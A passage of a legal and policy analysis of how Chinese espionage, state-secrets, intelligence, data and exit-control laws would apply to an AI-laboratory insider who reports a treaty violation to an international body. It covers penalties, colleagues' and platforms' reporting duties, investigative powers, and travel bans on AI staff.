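The number of documents can therefore greatly affect the sentence. An informant who sent one confidential test report would face a maximum of five years, but one who sent three would face between five and ten. For unclassified intelligence, only the harm can raise the sentence. If a report led foreign governments to impose sanctions, prosecutors could argue that it had done serious harm, so a more effective report might bring a longer sentence.

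Under Article 6 of the interpretation, sending state secrets to a foreign party over the internet falls under Article 111, which carries up to life imprisonment or even death. Publishing the same secrets online falls under Article 398, which carries at most seven years, even though any foreign government can then read them. This difference may not protect an informant who publishes, because prosecutors could argue that the publication was meant for a foreign recipient.

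### Administrative penalties for espionage

Some conduct is espionage under Article 4 without being a crime. In August 2022 Wu Yuliang, who presented the draft revision to the legislature, said that the existing law defined espionage unclearly and gave officials too little administrative enforcement power. Under the 2017 rules, if an act endangered state security but was not a crime, the state security organs could only issue a warning, though other departments could impose discipline.

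Since the revision, Article 54 of the Counterespionage Law has let state security bureaus warn an individual, fine them up to 50,000 yuan, or detain them for up to 15 days with a fine. If the person gained 50,000 yuan or more, the fine is one to five times the gain. Anyone who knowingly gives a spy information, money, premises or other help faces the same penalties. This could include a friend who lends an informant a computer. A company can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or more if it profited, and may lose its licence.

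Three kinds of conduct could fall between the administrative definition and the crimes:

- **The material is not intelligence.** A court can treat unclassified matter as intelligence only if it is unpublished or rules forbid its publication. The added phrase in Article 4 has no such limit. Someone who compiled a list of data centres from public tenders for a foreign organisation could fall within the phrase without having supplied intelligence.
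- **The person was careless.** Article 111 requires intent, including cases in which the person should have known that the material was sensitive. The law sets no mental standard for administrative penalties, and A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023) suggested that something like negligence might be enough.
- **The person went over to a spy agency without working for it.** The 2023 law calls this espionage, but Article 110 still requires the person to join the organisation or accept a task.

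An employee can commit an offence by copying a classified document, even before contacting anyone. Article 61 allows up to ten days' detention for unlawfully obtaining or holding classified material. Under the 2017 rules, people entitled to know a secret still hold it unlawfully if they privately take or keep a copy without completing the required formalities. An engineer with full access to a classified log would break this rule by taking it home without those formalities.

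Administrative cases also have fewer checks. When a crime may be involved, Article 38 requires the secrecy administration to determine, where necessary, whether the material is a state secret or intelligence. The law has no such requirement for a 15-day detention. The person may make a statement and request a hearing before the decision. Afterwards, they may seek review within 60 days of receiving the decision and sue within 15 days of the review's outcome, but by then they would probably have served the detention.

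An insider could also be pursued for a report that the authorities consider false. The 2017 rules let state security bureaus pursue acts other than espionage, including "fabricating or distorting facts" and spreading information that endangers state security. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* cites this as a sign that officials could read the law broadly, beyond spies, terrorists and dissidents. If Beijing denied a treaty violation, it could say that an accurate report of it distorted the facts.

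### How much the 2023 revision changed

Some lawyers think foreign companies overreacted to the revision. A&O Shearman argued that the new words about documents and data hardly changed the scope of criminal espionage, because the 2001 interpretation already covered unmarked material related to national security. In Table.Media's *The anti-espionage law is old wine in new bottles* (2023), the lawyer Kai Kim also saw only gradual changes from earlier practice.

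Others thought the law reached further. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) noted that, on a broad reading, the added phrase could cover "important data" (a category in China's data laws) and records from sectors such as telecommunications, energy and finance, though the firm saw no intention to target ordinary business. In The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023), Jeremy Daum of Yale observed that trying to acquire information related to national security or interests now counted as espionage, alongside collecting state secrets or intelligence. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023) reported that he also expected the vague wording to have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens in contact with foreigners.

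Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, accepted in *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law* that the law was already very broad but objected to broadening it further. He pointed out that investigators can hold a suspect incommunicado for six months before ordinary criminal procedure begins. In his view, careful distinctions between offences give little protection to someone already in custody.

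A&O Shearman's argument about the crimes is persuasive, but it should not reassure a potential informant, because it means that sending unpublished security-related material to a treaty body has been a serious crime since at least 2001. The revision matters more for minor cases, in which officials can now detain someone without proving a crime.

The Ministry of State Security defended the revised law in a bilingual statement in April 2025. It said that people would not be committing espionage if they were not acting for a foreign spy organisation and had not spied out, stolen, bought or illegally provided state secrets or intelligence. Its list of protected material is narrower than the statute's, since it omits the added category of other documents and data. The assurance still wouldn't cover an informant, who would probably be providing intelligence.

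### Rules on sending secrets, data and technology abroad

Article 28 of the State Secrets Law forbids mailing or shipping abroad any document or device that contains state secrets, and taking or transmitting one out of the country without approval. Article 29 prohibits illegally copying, recording or storing state secrets, sending them over the internet without the required protection, and mentioning them in private communications. An informant could break these rules even if the treaty body never received the file. Encrypting the file would not make the transfer lawful, because the sender would still lack approval.

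Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious. The people directly responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 500,000 in serious cases.

Article 36 clearly covers a laboratory that sends its server logs to an American export-control investigator. It applies less clearly to disclosures to a treaty body, since an international secretariat is not a foreign country's court or enforcement agency. The law defines data as recorded information, so an engineer who described a training run from memory could reasonably argue that Article 36 did not apply, but Article 111 would still cover the disclosure.

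**AI technology.** On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan, based on the ministry's announcement and a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. According to the post, the thresholds for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ floating-point operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The rules would ban exports of models trained on the state's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

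The same post said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers, had already completed registration and obtained rights to license their models overseas. On 25 October the controls were still a proposal, and the ministries were taking comments until 15 November. Anyone relying on the thresholds should check whether a final list has replaced them.

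Chinese rules on technology exports concern transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A written account of a treaty violation is none of these, so the proposed controls would probably not prohibit it. Sending model weights or a chip design would be riskier. The thresholds could also serve as evidence in a criminal case. An engineer working on a model above 10²⁶ operations would find it harder to claim they could not have known that the state considered the work sensitive.

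China may also create a specific offence for AI leaks. According to one unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies in mid-2026 discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. Two sources said the scope of the wider restrictions was still under discussion. Under such an offence, prosecutors might no longer have to show that a leak was a state secret or intelligence.

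### Whether a public-interest defence exists

The Counter-Espionage Law, Article 111 and the 2001 interpretation contain no public-interest defence and no exception for disclosing wrongdoing. Proof that the laboratory broke an international agreement would therefore not by itself lead to an acquittal.

The nearest general defence is necessity. Article 21 of the Criminal Law excuses someone who causes harm because they have no other way to avert a danger to the state, the public or an individual. An engineer might try to use it if an AI system was attacking a hospital network and the treaty body could help to stop it. A report that a laboratory had exceeded a compute limit last month would not describe a danger of that kind. The defence also fails if the action went further than necessary and caused undue harm, and a court might decide that telling Chinese officials would have been enough.

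Article 55 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows a lighter punishment, or none, for anyone who commits espionage and then surrenders voluntarily or performs meritorious service. The 2017 rules count exposing other offenders as meritorious service, so an informant might earn leniency by naming colleagues or contacts. Judges can also consider motive when choosing a sentence within the legal range.

Other countries also deny or limit a public-interest defence. American courts have not accepted one under the Espionage Act, and Canada's statutory defence for certain officials does not extend to the offence of passing secrets to foreign entities. Chinese law differs more in the material it covers, because Article 111 also applies to unclassified matters that a court considers intelligence.

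## What colleagues, employers and platforms must do for the security services

If the security services were looking for an employee who had reported to a treaty body, the employee's colleagues, their employer and online platforms would all have to help. Even without a request, citizens must report any espionage or leaks of state secrets they discover, and platforms must report posts that seem to contain state secrets. The best-known duty to help is in the National Intelligence Law, but it is vaguer than those in the Counter-Espionage Law and the State Secrets Law.

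### The National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) was the first public law on China's intelligence agencies. It covers the intelligence bodies of the MSS, the police and the armed forces. The legislature last amended it in April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018). These articles matter most to an informant:

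| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 7 | Every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep secret what they know of it |
| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect lawful rights and interests |
| 14 | The agencies may require organisations and citizens to give necessary help |
| 16 | Officers may enter restricted places, question people, and read or take files |
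| 27 | Anyone may complain about abuses by the agencies, and nobody may retaliate |
| 28 | Obstructing intelligence work can bring discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if it is a crime |
| 29 | Leaking state secrets about intelligence work carries the same penalties |

Suppose the MSS suspected that someone at a laboratory had described a secret training run to a treaty body. Officers could ask the system administrator for access records, the manager for a list of people who knew about the run, and the suspect's deskmate for an account of their conversations. All three would have to help. Article 7 would also forbid them to tell the suspect about the inquiry, so the suspect could work beside them for weeks without knowing that they had answered officers' questions.

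The secrecy duty in Article 7 is wider than the penalty in Article 29, which applies only to state secrets. A colleague who warned the informant might still face punishment under Article 28, since a warning could obstruct the investigation. Under Article 277 of the Criminal Law, deliberately obstructing state security work can bring up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious, even without violence or threats.

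The consequences for a colleague who merely declines to help are less clear. The American policy analyst Murray Scot Tanner pointed out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to assist. The law also does not explicitly let anyone refuse to answer officers' questions. A counter-espionage provision quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* treats a refusal to give legally required assistance as an intention to obstruct. That provision predates the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law and does not govern the Intelligence Law, but it suggests how officers might view a refusal.

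The law also limits the agencies. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or to disclose trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 makes them liable if they do. Under Article 27, the authority that receives a complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result. But Tanner noted that companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand while it is being challenged. An engineer could use Article 27 to object to an unlawful search of the laboratory, but not to report the laboratory's own breach of a treaty, unless an intelligence agency had also broken Chinese law or discipline in the process.

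The Data Security Law adds a further check on officers' access to data. Its 2020 draft required the police and state security bodies to go through "strict approval procedures" before obtaining data from private holders, and the final law kept this rule. *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, suggested that the rule could be a step towards limiting Article 14. But the approval comes from inside the state, not from a court, and the same provision obliges the data holder to cooperate. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

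### The dispute over Article 7

Most of the debate about Article 7 has concerned Chinese companies abroad, especially the telecommunications firm Huawei. Foreign governments wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence could order these companies to spy on their customers.

Tanner saw the new law as a shift from defence to offence. He argued that the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law mainly required people to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law obliged them to support China's own intelligence collection. He also stressed that this collection could be broad, because the law does not define intelligence and links it to a concept of national security that includes the economy, technology and culture.

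Gu Bin, a law scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, disagreed in a Financial Times article quoted by The Diplomat (2019). He accepted that citizens must support intelligence work but argued that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying", because such work has to be defensive. Bonnie Girard, who wrote the Diplomat article, replied that Gu had in effect conceded that citizens must spy on one another, with only the starting point in doubt.

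The Chinese government has repeatedly insisted that Huawei need not help gather intelligence in its overseas business, according to *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage* (Yang, 2019). This assurance does not cover a laboratory in Shenzhen whose employee is under investigation.

Jeremy Daum of Yale argued in a 2024 essay that the text matters less than both sides assume. He doubted that the legislature meant Article 7 to require people to actively gather or share information. Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and penalties apply only to obstruction. He thought Article 11 was the best guide to the law's focus. It directs the agencies to collect information on conduct that endangers national security and involves foreign parties, so that the state can prevent, stop or punish it. But he did not think this made anyone safe, because the state can spy whatever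 Article 7 means, and few people in China could meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services.

In *Kinas underrättelselag* ("China's intelligence law"), written for the Swedish National China Centre, Hanna Carlsson (2025) similarly concluded that the law confirmed an existing practice and made little practical difference to Chinese citizens. She argued that basic power relations and custom, rather than any statute, make it hard for people to refuse the authorities. A Government of Canada publication likewise described the law as making explicit what the agencies had long done.

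The May 2017 draft listed companies, social organisations and other bodies that had to help, while the final law refers only to "organisations" and citizens. Tanner saw this change as a concession, though one of uncertain value. Carlsson thought the legislature had deliberately chosen the general word so that no type of organisation would escape. The difference hardly matters for a Chinese AI company, because it is an organisation on either reading and its Chinese staff are citizens.

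Carlsson also concluded that the duty follows Chinese citizens abroad. The security services could therefore ask a former colleague in London or Singapore about an informant. She added that the services can put pressure on people of any nationality outside China through their relatives or property in China.

Daum and Carlsson's practical view is the most useful for insider reporting. The dispute over offence and defence is largely irrelevant here, because finding someone who has passed secrets to a foreign organisation is defensive work even on Gu's reading. Such work also fits the description in Article 11, at least where officials believe that the foreign recipient colluded with the informant. Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law separately requires every citizen and organisation to support counter-espionage work and keep its secrets, so repealing Article 7 of the Intelligence Law would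 do little to help an informant.

### Duties to report espionage and leaks

Article 16 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly to the state security authorities. If the person tells the police or another state body, that body must pass the report on at once. The authorities must keep that person's identity confidential.

An engineer who learned that a colleague planned to contact a treaty body would have to decide whether this was espionage, which might depend on whether the colleague and the treaty body had colluded. Few engineers could judge that with confidence, and a cautious one would report the plan and let the Ministry of State Security decide.

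Article 47 of the State Secrets Law imposes a separate duty to respond to leaks, whether or not espionage is involved. According to the text published in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), officials and other citizens who find that a state secret has leaked, or may leak, must immediately take remedial measures and promptly inform the relevant body, which must act at once and notify the secrecy administration. Because the duty covers secrets that "may" leak, seeing a colleague copy a classified test report onto a personal drive could be enough to trigger it.

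The penalties for failing to report are weaker than these duties suggest. The Counter-Espionage Law sets no specific penalty for an ordinary citizen who doesn't volunteer a report, though an employer may discipline someone who ignored a leak under the State Secrets Law's general provision on other breaches. Refusing to cooperate with investigators carries heavier penalties. Under Article 60 of the Counter-Espionage Law, a person who knows of someone else's espionage crime and refuses to give investigators information can receive a warning or up to ten days' detention, with a fine of up to 30,000 yuan. In serious cases, Article 311 of the Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison.

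### The hotline and rewards

The state has made reporting easy. A national telephone line, 12339, has taken reports of suspected espionage since November 2015, according to Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies* (2017). In April 2018 the MSS opened a website that accepts reports in Chinese and English. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the site offered rewards for information on anyone suspected of buying or selling state secrets. The site also invited reports of foreigners meeting people in China who had endangered state security or were strongly suspected of it. A meeting between a treaty official and a suspected informant could fit that description.

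A reward scheme that took effect in April 2017 offered up to 500,000 yuan, then about $73,000. The MSS issued national reward rules in June 2022. KTVZ's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs* describes four levels, from less than 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000. Some people receive a certificate instead, termed a "spiritual reward" in the rules. Officers check each report before giving a reward, and it must identify particular people or actions and contain information new to the authorities.

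If several people offer the same information, the rules favour whoever reported it first, according to a wire report carried by WHBL. If an informant confided in two colleagues, each would know that the other might report, and whoever waited could lose the reward and have to explain their silence. The money would probably not persuade a well-paid AI researcher, for whom fear of investigation would be a stronger motive, but it might matter more to a cleaner, driver or neighbour who noticed something unusual.

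Sixth Tone reported that an MSS representative said the 2022 rules would motivate the public against growing infiltration and theft by foreign intelligence agencies. The Government of Canada publication described such appeals as social mobilisation and traced the technical side back to at least 2011, when security officials in Liaoning province announced a number for text-message tips. There are no public figures on how many reports come from colleagues or how many lead to a real case. The rules are therefore better evidence of the incentives of the people around an informant than of the informant's chance of being discovered.

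### What platforms must do

Article 34 of the State Secrets Law gives network operators four duties when they find that information published over a public network may leak state secrets:

- stop transmitting it immediately
- preserve the relevant records
- report it to the secrecy administration, the police or the state security authorities
- delete it, and treat the equipment involved, if those authorities demand it

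Operators must also supervise what their users post and cooperate with investigations of suspected leaks. The police, the state security authorities, the telecommunications regulator and the secrecy administration can penalise an operator that fails to comply.

The 2024 revision made these duties stricter. According to NPC Observer's comparison, the 2010 law required action when published information involved a leak of state secrets, while the current law requires it when the information is only suspected of involving one. Platforms cannot see the unpublished catalogues that list what is secret, so they have a strong reason to remove anything doubtful. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection said the spread of digital technology had made secrets increasingly hard to manage, according to China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024). China Daily also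 reported that the implementing regulation requires internet operators to set up mechanisms for exposing and handling violations and prepare emergency plans for leaks.

If an engineer posted evidence of a treaty violation on a Chinese social network, the post might disappear before anyone abroad saw it, and the operator would keep a record and send it to the authorities. The duty to stop and report applies less clearly to a private message, because nobody has published it. The duty to cooperate is not limited to published material, so investigators of a suspected leak could require the operator to produce its records of private communications.

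The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and it counts anyone who owns or manages a network as an operator. A laboratory that runs its own network would therefore have to keep logs and give technical support to the police and state security authorities, much as a telephone company does.

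### What employers must do

Article 12 of the Counter-Espionage Law makes every company and other organisation in China primarily responsible for counter-espionage precautions among its own staff, including education. If a company neglects this duty, the state security authorities can summon its managers and order it to improve. In serious cases, the managers responsible may face discipline.

State security bodies can also designate an organisation as a key unit for counter-espionage. A key unit must set up internal rules, assign a department to the work, protect sensitive places and equipment, and check on staff during the cooling-off period after they leave secret posts. The authorities do not publish a general list of key units, so outsiders may not know whether a particular AI laboratory is one.

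The State Secrets Law places further duties on a laboratory that handles state secrets. Article 31 requires it to build facilities that monitor its information systems, so that it can find and deal with security risks. Article 44 requires it to check regularly how its secrets-related personnel carry out their duties. A laboratory that followed the law closely might notice an unusual download or a copied file before the security services knew of any report.

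Managers at a laboratory that was breaking a treaty would have their own reasons to find an informant. They could present the search as ordinary compliance with the law, which would require them to report any signs of espionage or a leak that they found. A manager who privately agreed with the informant would still risk discipline for doing nothing.

### Questioning and device inspection

The Counter-Espionage Law gives state security officers these powers while they investigate espionage:

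| Power | Article | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people and organisations for information, on showing identification | 24 | No separate approval |
| Inspect electronic devices, facilities and related programs | 25 | Head of a state security body at city level or above |
| Read and collect files, data, materials and items | 26 | The same |
| Summon someone suspected of breaking the law | 27 | Head of the department handling the case |
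| Search a suspect's body, belongings or premises | 28 | Head of a state security body at city level or above |

None of these powers requires approval from a court or a prosecutor. Officers can normally question a summoned person for up to eight hours, or up to 24 if the case is complicated and may lead to administrative detention or a criminal charge. Anyone questioned about espionage must answer truthfully, and Chinese criminal procedure does not give suspects a right to silence.

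Article 25 lets officers inspect the devices of "relevant" individuals and organisations, not only suspects, so they could inspect the phone of a colleague who had only exchanged messages with the informant. Under MSS procedural rules in force since July 2024, officers normally prepare a written inspection notice. In an emergency they can inspect a device on the spot by showing their credentials, but they still need approval from the head of a city-level body. The law limits the collection of files and data to what a counter-espionage task requires, but the organisation seeking the material decides what the task requires.

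The secrecy administration can also investigate. Under Article 52 of the State Secrets Law, its officials may read materials, question people, take temporary custody of equipment and documents, and run technical tests. Individuals must cooperate. If the officials suspect a crime, they must transfer the case to the authorities that handle prosecutions. A routine check on a missing file could thus reach the MSS even if there was no sign of foreign contact at the start.

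### Why consulting a colleague is risky

Someone who suspects a violation would want to check their understanding of the evidence with a colleague. That conversation could break the ban on mentioning state secrets in private, most clearly if the colleague works in another part of the project and has no right to the information.

A colleague who hears of an insider's plan to contact a treaty body may be legally required to report it. If the colleague stays silent and investigators later find out about the conversation, the colleague must describe it or risk punishment. Even checking a draft of the insider's report could count as assisting espionage.

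Many colleagues might still keep quiet, out of friendship or because they agreed with the informant, but the risk of being reported grows with each person consulted. As a hypothetical example, if each of five colleagues independently had a one in ten chance of reporting the conversation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 41%. A treaty body would have more confidence in a report that two insiders had confirmed, but an informant could find a second witness only by taking this risk.

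Consulting a lawyer instead is also risky for an insider. Article 38 of China's Lawyers Law requires lawyers to keep their clients' confidences, except for information about crimes against national security that a client is committing or preparing to commit. Those crimes include supplying secrets or intelligence abroad, under Article 111 of the Criminal Law. Tanner also noted that rules issued in 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security, which gives lawyers another reason to avoid such clients.

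## Whether the person can leave China

Most Chinese AI researchers can probably leave the country on an ordinary passport, but those who know most about secret or strategically important work may need permission. People in designated secret posts need permission for every trip abroad, and restrictions usually continue for one to five years after they leave the post. Since early 2026, according to press reports, officials have imposed a similar requirement on some prominent people at private AI companies, and have more recently extended it to some of their spouses and children.

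The Exit and Entry Administration Law counts a trip from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan as an exit, so an engineer barred from leaving China may not travel to those places either.

### Exit approval for people in secret posts

Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires secrets-related personnel to get approval before leaving the country. These are people whom an organisation has formally designated as holding posts with access to state secrets. The authorities must refuse if they believe the person's departure would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The article doesn't require any sign that the person intends to reveal a secret, and it provides no appeal.

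A request to travel abroad goes through the employer. Under the State Council's 2024 implementing regulation, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion, and whoever has authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel makes the decision. The traveller must receive secrecy training and report relevant matters that arise abroad. An engineer on a classified project would therefore have to explain the trip to the laboratory they wanted to report.

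An engineer at a private laboratory would normally join this group by taking a post under a classified state contract. The engineer would know, because the law requires people in such posts to pass a review, undergo training and sign a secrecy undertaking. Seeing a secret document does not automatically make someone part of the group.

### The cooling-off period

The restrictions continue after the person leaves the secret post. Article 46 calls this time the cooling-off period, during which the person may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The law does not set its length. Official secrecy guidance gives the usual range for each grade of personnel:

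| Grade | Material the post usually involves | Usual cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|
| Core (*hexin*) | Top secret | 3 to 5 years |
| Important (*zhongyao*) | Secret | 2 to 3 years |
| General (*yiban*) | Confidential | 1 to 2 years |

The employer sets the length of the period within these ranges. The period starts when the person leaves the secret post, even if they stay with the company, so an engineer who moved to an unclassified project could serve it while still employed. Article 46 does not forbid all travel during this period, and an employer could still approve a trip. If someone seriously breaks the rules, the employer must report it to the secrecy administration, which takes action with other departments.

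If a treaty body waited until a core engineer could travel, it might hear about a training run five years after it happened. The engineer's account could still prove that a laboratory had broken an agreement, but it would come too late to stop the run or to find the model before its developer used it. The engineer's duty of secrecy also has no end date, so the report would still be unlawful after the cooling-off period ended.

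### Exit bans

China can ban people from leaving even if they have never held a secret post. Under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the MSS can stop any Chinese citizen from leaving for a set period if the person might endanger national security, or cause major damage to national interests, once abroad. The MSS does not need to suspect an offence. State security bodies at provincial level or above can also have the immigration service stop anyone suspected of espionage. The law sets no maximum length for the ban, but the authorities must lift it when the reason for it no longer exists.

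Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, adds other grounds for barring someone from leaving. Suspects and defendants in criminal cases may not leave. A court can stop someone who has an unresolved civil case, which could include an employer's lawsuit over trade secrets. Departments of the State Council can also bar a citizen who might endanger national security and interests. Under the Passport Law, the passport office can refuse to issue a passport on similar security grounds, which would also stop a person from leaving.

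In July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed a further regulation, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced as a measure to standardise border administration and protect travellers' rights as well as national security. It took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in the bilingual text of Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), sets out three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving:

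| Conduct | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Violating rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | None stated |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the provincial government where the person lives | 6 months to 3 years from return |
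| Obtaining travel documents by fraud, or crossing the border illegally, if the person received administrative detention for it | The immigration service | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty |

The ground for exit bans that covers activity abroad could apply to an engineer who met treaty officials on a foreign trip and then came home. Prosecution would be the greater danger, but officials could impose an exit ban without a conviction. The technology ground is less of a threat to someone who only described a training run, because China's export rules probably do not cover a description. But the limits of those rules are unclear, so Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advise companies to check whether even conversations could count as transferring controlled technology or data.

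Under Article 3, officers may ask why someone is travelling and require documents and electronic data to support the answer. If the traveller makes a false statement, they can refuse permission to leave. They could therefore stop an engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but had arranged to meet a treaty official.

The regulation provides some protection against arbitrary bans. Article 6 requires the authority imposing a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. Song and Guan say this notice must come before the ban takes effect, but the published text sets no such deadline. The authority need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A suspected informant would probably fall under this exception and might learn of the ban only at passport control.

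### How far the 2026 regulation reaches

Song and Guan emphasise that the regulation does not introduce a general system of exit approval, and that officials are not allowed to stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer. China's internet regulator also said the rules were aimed at people who break the law across borders, not travellers with a genuine reason for their trip, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

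Others expect the authorities to use the wording more freely. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust the definition easily. He added that outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only once there were cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore saw the regulation as a message that China would act against leaks in sensitive fields.

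Song and Guan's reading fits the regulation's technology ground, which requires a violation by the individual, but it is less reassuring under the older laws. Under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the MSS can bar someone from leaving because of what they might do abroad, and an engineer's knowledge of a secret AI project could itself raise that concern.

Foreign staff of Chinese laboratories can also be barred from leaving. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop foreigners who are suspects or defendants in criminal cases, and courts can stop those with unresolved civil cases. Chong cited Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities took into custody in Yunnan in June 2026, as a reminder that China could prevent many kinds of people from leaving. Beijing said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law and rejected US claims that it was holding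 him improperly.

### Warnings and held passports in 2025

The first widely reported restriction on AI personnel was advice to avoid the United States. On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were giving this advice to leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials mainly worried that experts might divulge confidential information about China's progress. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that officials also feared the United States might have executives detained to gain leverage in negotiations, and noted that Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

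There was no formal ban. According to GZERO Media (2025), the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. The warnings may therefore have reflected local instructions as well as a national policy. The State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The first report about a particular laboratory came two weeks later, on 14 March, from The Information, a US technology news site. *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025), which cited three people familiar with DeepSeek, reported that company executives had "in recent weeks" forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. It also reported that the Zhejiang provincial government was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

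The same article was the source for reports, including one by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave without approval. How many people this affected is unclear. The Decoder, a German AI news site, put DeepSeek's whole staff at about 130 and said nobody had confirmed whether management or the government was behind the restrictions.

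Later accounts differ on when employees began handing in their passports. The phrase "in recent weeks" points to February or early March 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives March, when the press first reported it. Bloomberg has dated curbs on staff at DeepSeek and other companies to early 2026, but it was describing approval by government agencies, not passports held by an employer, and an employee could have been subject to both.

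### The Manus exit bans

The best-documented restriction concerns two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The American company Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion, and Chinese regulators began investigating the sale the next month.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to a Financial Times report citing three people, and adds that the founders faced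 no charges. They could still travel within China, according to a Reuters story in Mint, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and the Ministry of Public Security did not immediately comment.

In April China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban after the parties unwound the deal, and that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon (cited in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*). An informed source told Lianhe Zaobao on 8 October that the restrictions on both men had ended (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). Xiao was already in Singapore on 28 September, so his ban lasted at most about six months.

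None of these reports names the legal ground for the bans. It was most likely the national-security provision in Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, since the new regulation was not yet in force. In a similar case today, officials could apply the regulation's technology ground if they found a breach of export rules.

The Manus case shows that officials can keep AI executives in China for months during a regulatory review without charging them, and that living abroad does not protect someone who comes back for a meeting. The case was about selling a company, so it is not evidence of how China would treat an informant. The exit ban ended after the government got the result it wanted from the deal. There is no report that either founder appealed.

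### Approval for selected staff and their families

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed government approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that agencies had notified founders, researchers and executives. The authorities were choosing people by their individual importance to the country, so a specialist could need approval even if their manager did not.

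This was a change in two respects. First, travel controls are unusual in private firms, although state-owned enterprises commonly hold senior executives' passports and Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. Second, requiring approval lets officials block a trip, whereas some private-sector AI engineers had previously had to report foreign trips without necessarily needing permission.

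In late September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives, such as spouses and children, who now need Beijing's approval even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Departments had told several people that their families' travel needed clearance, and officials planned to add more names over time. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone already on the list. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg about either report.

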